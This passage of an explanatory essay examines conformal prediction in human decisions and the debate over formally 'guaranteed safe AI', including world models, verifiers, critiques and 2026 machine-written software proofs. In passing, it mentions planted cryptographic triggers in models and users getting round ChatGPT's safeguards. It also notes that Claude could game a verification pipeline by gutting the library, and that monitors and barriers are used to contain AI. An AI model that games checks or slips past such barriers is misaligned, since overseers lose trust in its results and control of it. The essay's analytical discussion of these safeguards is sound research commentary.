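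The matching rates are weak evidence for this. Someone who ignored 8% of the sets at random would also match the coverage rate, but would mostly reject sets that contained the right answer. Participants also saw the correct answer after every choice, so they could learn how reliable the sets were. Doctors rarely get such quick feedback.

Zhang and colleagues say it is unclear whether people misread coverage guarantees in the ways they misread confidence intervals. Such a misreading would have done little harm in their experiment. On ordinary images, coverage was 96.1% for sets with at most one label and 94.6% for sets of two to 15, so the 95% average was nearly right for both. It would do far more harm with the intensive-care predictions, where the sets missed most of the deaths.

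Better evidence supports set size as a useful signal of difficulty. In the experiments by Cresswell and colleagues, even people who got no help did worse on the cases for which the model produced larger sets, so a doctor could use set size to decide which cases deserve more time. Single-answer sets improved people's accuracy most.

Even a person who understands the guarantee may not know how to act on it. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a prediction set is underdefined. Suppose a set for a skin lesion contains "harmless mole" and "melanoma". A doctor might reasonably respond differently to a 2% chance of melanoma than to a 50% chance, but the set is the same in both cases. A well-calibrated probability for each diagnosis would be more useful for that decision.

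Another option is to forbid people from choosing answers outside the set. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez in which people tended to do better under this rule than when they could choose freely, provided the model was well calibrated. The rule also prevents people from correcting the model when the set omits the right answer, so a doctor who recognised a disease missing from the set could not diagnose it.

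## The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Most of the guarantees described so far concern a model's output, such as a label, a dose or an advisory. In 2024, seventeen researchers proposed guarantees about the effects of that output. David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and Joar Skalse of Oxford University led the writing of their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which argues that AI systems in safety-critical roles should meet standards as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that testing alone cannot establish that they do. Critics answer that nobody can describe the outside world accurately enough for proofs about it to mean much.

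### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. Without this model, a proof can only relate inputs to outputs, as the aircraft-advisory proofs do. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or a proved limit on the probability that it does.

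A vaccine store is simple enough to work through. Suppose an AI system switches the store's cooling on or off every ten minutes and tries to save electricity. The three parts could be:

- a specification that the temperature stays between 2 and 8 °C
- a world model in which ten minutes without cooling warms the store by 0.1 to 0.3 °C, and ten minutes with cooling lowers the temperature by 0.2 to 0.5 °C
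- a verifier that approves "off" only at 7.7 °C or below, and "on" only at 2.5 °C or above

If the temperature starts in the permitted range, at least one command is always available, and every approved command keeps the temperature in range for the next ten minutes. The same argument applies at each later step, so the temperature stays in range for any number of steps. As with the braking filter described earlier, the proof concerns only the approved commands, so the AI system can be a network of any size.

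The proof does not cover a power cut or a door left open, because the world model leaves them out. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a formula for such errors. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε in each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With an ε of one in a million, the risk for the vaccine store is at most 0.014% over a day (144 steps) and 5.1% over a year. ε has to be estimated from records, since no proof supplies it. By the rule of three, supporting an ε of one in a million would take about 57 years of data from one store without a departure from the model.

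The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Part | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a learned simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification (0–7) | 1: the impressions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
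| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 5: automated attacks that use the system's internal states | 9: a proved limit on the probability of failure |

At level 5 for world models, the proof covers every possible world, so it needs no model. Level 10 for verifiers requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. The vaccine store would reach level 10 on the verifier scale. If refrigeration engineers had audited the model, the store would also reach level 3 on the other two scales. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, where the user at least knows how much the verifier has not checked.

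Their definition also requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification. The list of such effects is short for a vaccine store but very long for a chatbot with millions of users, and most of the dispute is about systems like the chatbot.

### The case that only proof is enough

Two of the 17 researchers, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had already made a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They argue that testing is weak against an opponent cleverer than the testers, because testers can only try the attacks they think of. A proof covers every attack in a stated class, including those no person would have imagined, and no system can do what is mathematically impossible, however intelligent it becomes.

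Tegmark and Omohundro add that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people could accept a design from an AI system they distrust if it comes with a valid proof. They want to build up from simple parts, starting with sensors and chips that provably meet their specifications, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the underlying hardware. Their examples include computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside an approved location.

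*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes the milder claim that proof should be used alongside other methods. It argues against relying on tests by pointing out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A malicious developer can even plant a trigger in a model and make the trigger cryptographically hard to detect. The paper also draws an analogy with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

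The argument about clever adversaries is a convincing criticism of testing but a weaker case for proof, because a clever adversary will look for whatever the world model omits. Someone who wanted to spoil the vaccines would ignore the AI system and chill the thermometer, and the verifier would then approve "off" while the store overheated. A more capable adversary therefore requires a more accurate world model.

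### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson's central argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and guarantees about the physical world do not follow from them. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool called PropCheck to guarantee that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore only reduce a 50% chance of failure to about 40%.

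Dickson also points out that such proofs would be worth a lot of money even if nobody worried about AI. If they were practical, drones and self-driving cars would already come with them, and none do. Engineers model bridges and buildings before construction, but they treat the results as estimates.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by one of the proposal's co-authors, concedes that every guarantee is about a model and that every model is imperfect. It argues that a model can still be true without being exact. For example, a model might state only that the temperature is below 50 degrees. If the temperature always stays below 50, any safety property proved from that model holds in reality. The vaccine store's model works this way, since it gives ranges for warming and cooling. Formal methods researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation.

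This is a good answer if the ranges can be wide enough to be true and narrow enough to be useful. Suppose the engineers widen the vaccine model to allow for an open door, which warms the store by up to 4 °C in ten minutes even with the cooling on. Two such steps could warm it by 8 °C, more than the whole 6-degree range, so no sequence of commands is provably safe and the verifier has to reject them all. Interval bounds for neural networks have the same weakness. How often real systems need ranges too wide to be useful is an empirical question, and neither Dickson nor the reply gives a count.

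The reply's own example, a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, illustrates the problem. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest thing to model. Simulating it with three imaginary springs was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players. But a robot can win most of its matches with a model that is often slightly wrong, and the reply acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on this model's error.

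For such cases, it relies on a second safeguard, in which a monitor compares events with the model's predictions and a simpler backup controller takes over when they diverge. This also answers Dickson's complaint that any guarantee would cover only a short time. The verifier only has to prove that after the next step or two, an ordinary thermostat could still bring the vaccine store back to the right temperature, rather than approve a whole day's plan. However, the arrangement depends on mistakes being reversible, so a backup controller would not help once someone had released a virus.

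### The DNA example

The two sides disagree most sharply about machines that make DNA to order. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict how a new virus would affect a person is to simulate the virus and the body together for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell with 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, makes the same objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He estimates that proving DNA safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

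A commenter on Dickson's essay calls this a straw man, since the proposal was for synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. That property is much easier to prove. A developer could list the genetic sequences of known pathogens and prove that the machine rejects every order containing one, without modeling the human body.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* supports both readings. One passage describes the narrow property. A later example describes a "bioengineering agent" that uses a world model of the relationship between molecular structure and disease to verify, for any given sequence, whether the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Dickson's objection is strong against this broader version but does not defeat the narrow one. However, the narrow version does not protect anyone from a pathogen that is missing from the list, and new pathogens are a large part of what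 people fear from more capable AI.

Dickson also objects that even a perfect model needs detailed measurements of a body's present state to predict what will happen to that body. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, which people still had to proofread.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that only exact predictions need exact starting conditions. If the vaccine store's thermometer is accurate to within 0.2 °C, the verifier can lower the highest reading at which it approves "off" from 7.7 °C to 7.5 °C, and the proof still holds. The reply is right about quantities that people can measure to within a known margin. It is less convincing about whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that nobody knows to within a useful margin. The 2024 paper concedes in a footnote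 that even with a perfect model of physics, such facts would have to be inferred from data.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. But an attacker needs to find only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out every harmful outcome, which may take a much better model. A model that exists only inside an AI system is also no help to people who need to audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to model human behaviour both accurately and understandably. They suggest listing a range of possible behaviours for each person and proving safety for all of them, but the resulting model may again be too vague for anything to be approved.

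### Whether anyone can specify harm

An accurate world model would not settle what counts as harm. Dickson gives the example of a chatbot answer that someone might use to mislead people. The recipient could post it online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the developer doesn't know whose minds to model. It is also unclear what the specification should forbid, since a genuine photograph can mislead out of context.

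*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the same difficulty and reviews several ways around it:

- A rule against advice that the AI system "believes" to be harmful would need less knowledge of the world, but it requires a reliable way to read beliefs from a network.
- A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary conditions and fail once a powerful system optimises for it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law.
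- A specification learned from human choices may fit those choices and still be wrong, because many different sets of preferences would explain the same choices.
- A cautious rule, such as giving the system no incentive to influence the outside world, may be sufficient for safety but also rules out much useful work.

The paper suggests that safety may be easier to specify for a whole system. Engineers can formally define what it means for a car to hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally define what makes an image show one. The paper also predicts that AI will help by proposing and criticising specifications, and by finding cases where two candidate specifications give different results.

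Its general reply is that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, so the difficulty is not unique to this one. That is only partly true, because people who judge an AI system's answers one at a time can recognise harmful advice without being able to define it. Verification requires the definition in advance, and any mistake in it applies to every case the proof covers.

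### Undecidability

Some sceptics base their objection on a theorem rather than on practical difficulty. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem later extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. No general method can therefore verify the behaviour of every program.

Omohundro answers that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software because they can design their systems to be verifiable. The theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as Turing's own proof about a factorial routine. A verifier can also reject any program it cannot decide, though it will then reject some safe ones.

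This answer deals with the theorem, which was in any case a poor objection to verifying a single run of a neural network, because the run ends after a fixed number of operations and complete verifiers for ReLU networks exist. The time these verifiers need limits their use (see the section on computer proofs).

Designing networks for verification has limits, because developers choose a network's architecture but not the calculations it learns, and networks that are easier to verify have so far been less accurate. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest replacing networks with ordinary software where possible, perhaps by extracting what a network has learned and rewriting it as code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such software could compete at the tasks machine learning does best. He would gladly use it where it can, but networks would still perform the remaining tasks, and the risks of using them there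 would remain.

Design also helps less when the property concerns something outside the system. A programmer can write a program that provably never overflows its own memory, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database would require a model of that database and of every other system the program might reach.

### Moving the difficulty

Hatfield-Dodds's most general objection is that even if all three parts can be built, someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He tells supporters of the approach that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather spend that effort listing the possible threats directly and asking why each one would or wouldn't be a problem. He still wants formal verification to be one of the approaches used, but criticizes papers that claim too much for it.

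He also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for current verification tools. The proposal avoids this problem when the verifier checks only individual outputs, as in the vaccine store, and not how the AI system produced them. The guarantee then depends entirely on the world model and the specification.

Supporters reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. Explicit assumptions may still be false, but they are easier to correct than those implicit in a set of test cases. Supporters also argue that developers could reuse one world model for many AI systems, which would spread the cost of building it.

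Shifting the difficulty from the AI system to its surroundings is worthwhile when the surroundings are simpler than the system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of chess, where the rules fit on a page but a program that plays well is very complicated. A vaccine store is also simpler than a neural network. But a society of people who read a chatbot's answers is much more complicated than the chatbot, so shifting the difficulty there makes the task harder. Much of the disagreement comes from the two sides having different examples in mind.

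### Machine-written proofs of software

When these arguments appeared, proofs also took a lot of work. The seL4 microkernel, the core of a small operating system, took two person-years to build and about twenty to verify. Omohundro expected AI systems to prove theorems as well as a mathematics PhD by 2026, while Dickson doubted that advances in AI would help with formal models before it was too late.

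Omohundro was right about the proofs. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* reports that the best model in a test of 189 programming tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini, produced a successful proof 3.6% of the time with one attempt per task. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems.

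The next month, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem applied the same ability to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading structured documents. It adds that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression software follows its published standard.

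*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains how the work on the libraries avoided writing specifications. Many projects already have fuzz tests, short programs that feed random data to a library to see whether it crashes. The pipeline combines such a test with the library into one executable and automatically generates the theorem that this executable never crashes. Claude then writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and a separate program checks it. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version. Claude could cheat by rewriting the library to do nothing, so the pipeline penalises repairs and logs them for auditors.

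The theorem guarantees that, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the executable finishes normally, without memory errors or failed internal checks, whatever the modelled operating system does. A user still has to trust that the test and the theorem express the right property, that the models of the processor and operating system are accurate, and that the proof checker and the computer it runs on work correctly. The models cover programs that do one thing at a time on RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof about a program for x86 processors, which are found in most PCs and servers and are much harder to model.

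The main weakness is that a fuzz test uses the library in only one way. Lim and colleagues wrote a small example library that opens a stream of data, reads part of it and closes it. Its fuzz test reads once, and the pipeline proves that this never crashes. But if a program reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for another 40, the library reads 16 bytes past the end. Programs normally read in pieces, so the library is unsafe even though the theorem is true. Lim and colleagues propose tests that cover every legitimate sequence of calls, and have released such tests for 29 libraries. They expect these to be harder to prove, and offer them as a challenge to AI provers.

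The software that runs the proved code can also contain errors. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime.

Specialists have reached a similar conclusion to Hatfield-Dodds's. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that combining AI with formal methods is excellent for finding bugs, but that the bottleneck has moved to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field but still does not feel confident in a system after hearing that someone has verified it.

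### From code to the behaviour of a network

Easy proofs about code do not lead directly to proofs about what a network does. A property of code such as "never crashes" means the same thing for every library and requires no definition of harm. A theorem about a library has to model a processor and an operating system, which follow rules that people wrote down. Programmers also gave each part of the library a purpose, and a proof can follow those purposes step by step.

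A language model has none of these advantages. The code that runs it is fairly short, and Claude might well be able to prove that the code never crashes and multiplies its numbers correctly. That proof would hold equally for a model that gives dangerous advice, because the advice depends on the learned weights, and the proof assumes nothing about them. Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal contributed to the software project, but their 2024 proofs about neural networks, described earlier, concerned only toy models. Faster proof-writing may help with neural networks too, but it does not supply a definition of harm or make the small unexplained errors in a network cancel out.

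The 2026 results strengthen one part of Tegmark and Omohundro's programme. Omohundro has said that he focuses on protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI, which requires software without security holes and hardware that leaks no secrets. Filters, monitors and access controls are ordinary programs, so proofs about them have become much more practical. These proofs make a barrier around an AI system harder to break, but they don't cover what the system may do through the channels the barrier permits.

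ARIA continues to fund research in this area through its Safeguarded AI programme. The *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* describes a future in which people can trust AI to work in fields that now require human oversight at every step, with stronger guarantees than a human team could give. One part of the programme funds long-term, speculative work on theory and tools that would let AI-assisted formal methods handle more problems. The other pays teams to apply methods that already work to important practical problems. Teams in the second part could test Dickson's objections directly by publishing a world model for a physical system and a record of how often events departed from the model.
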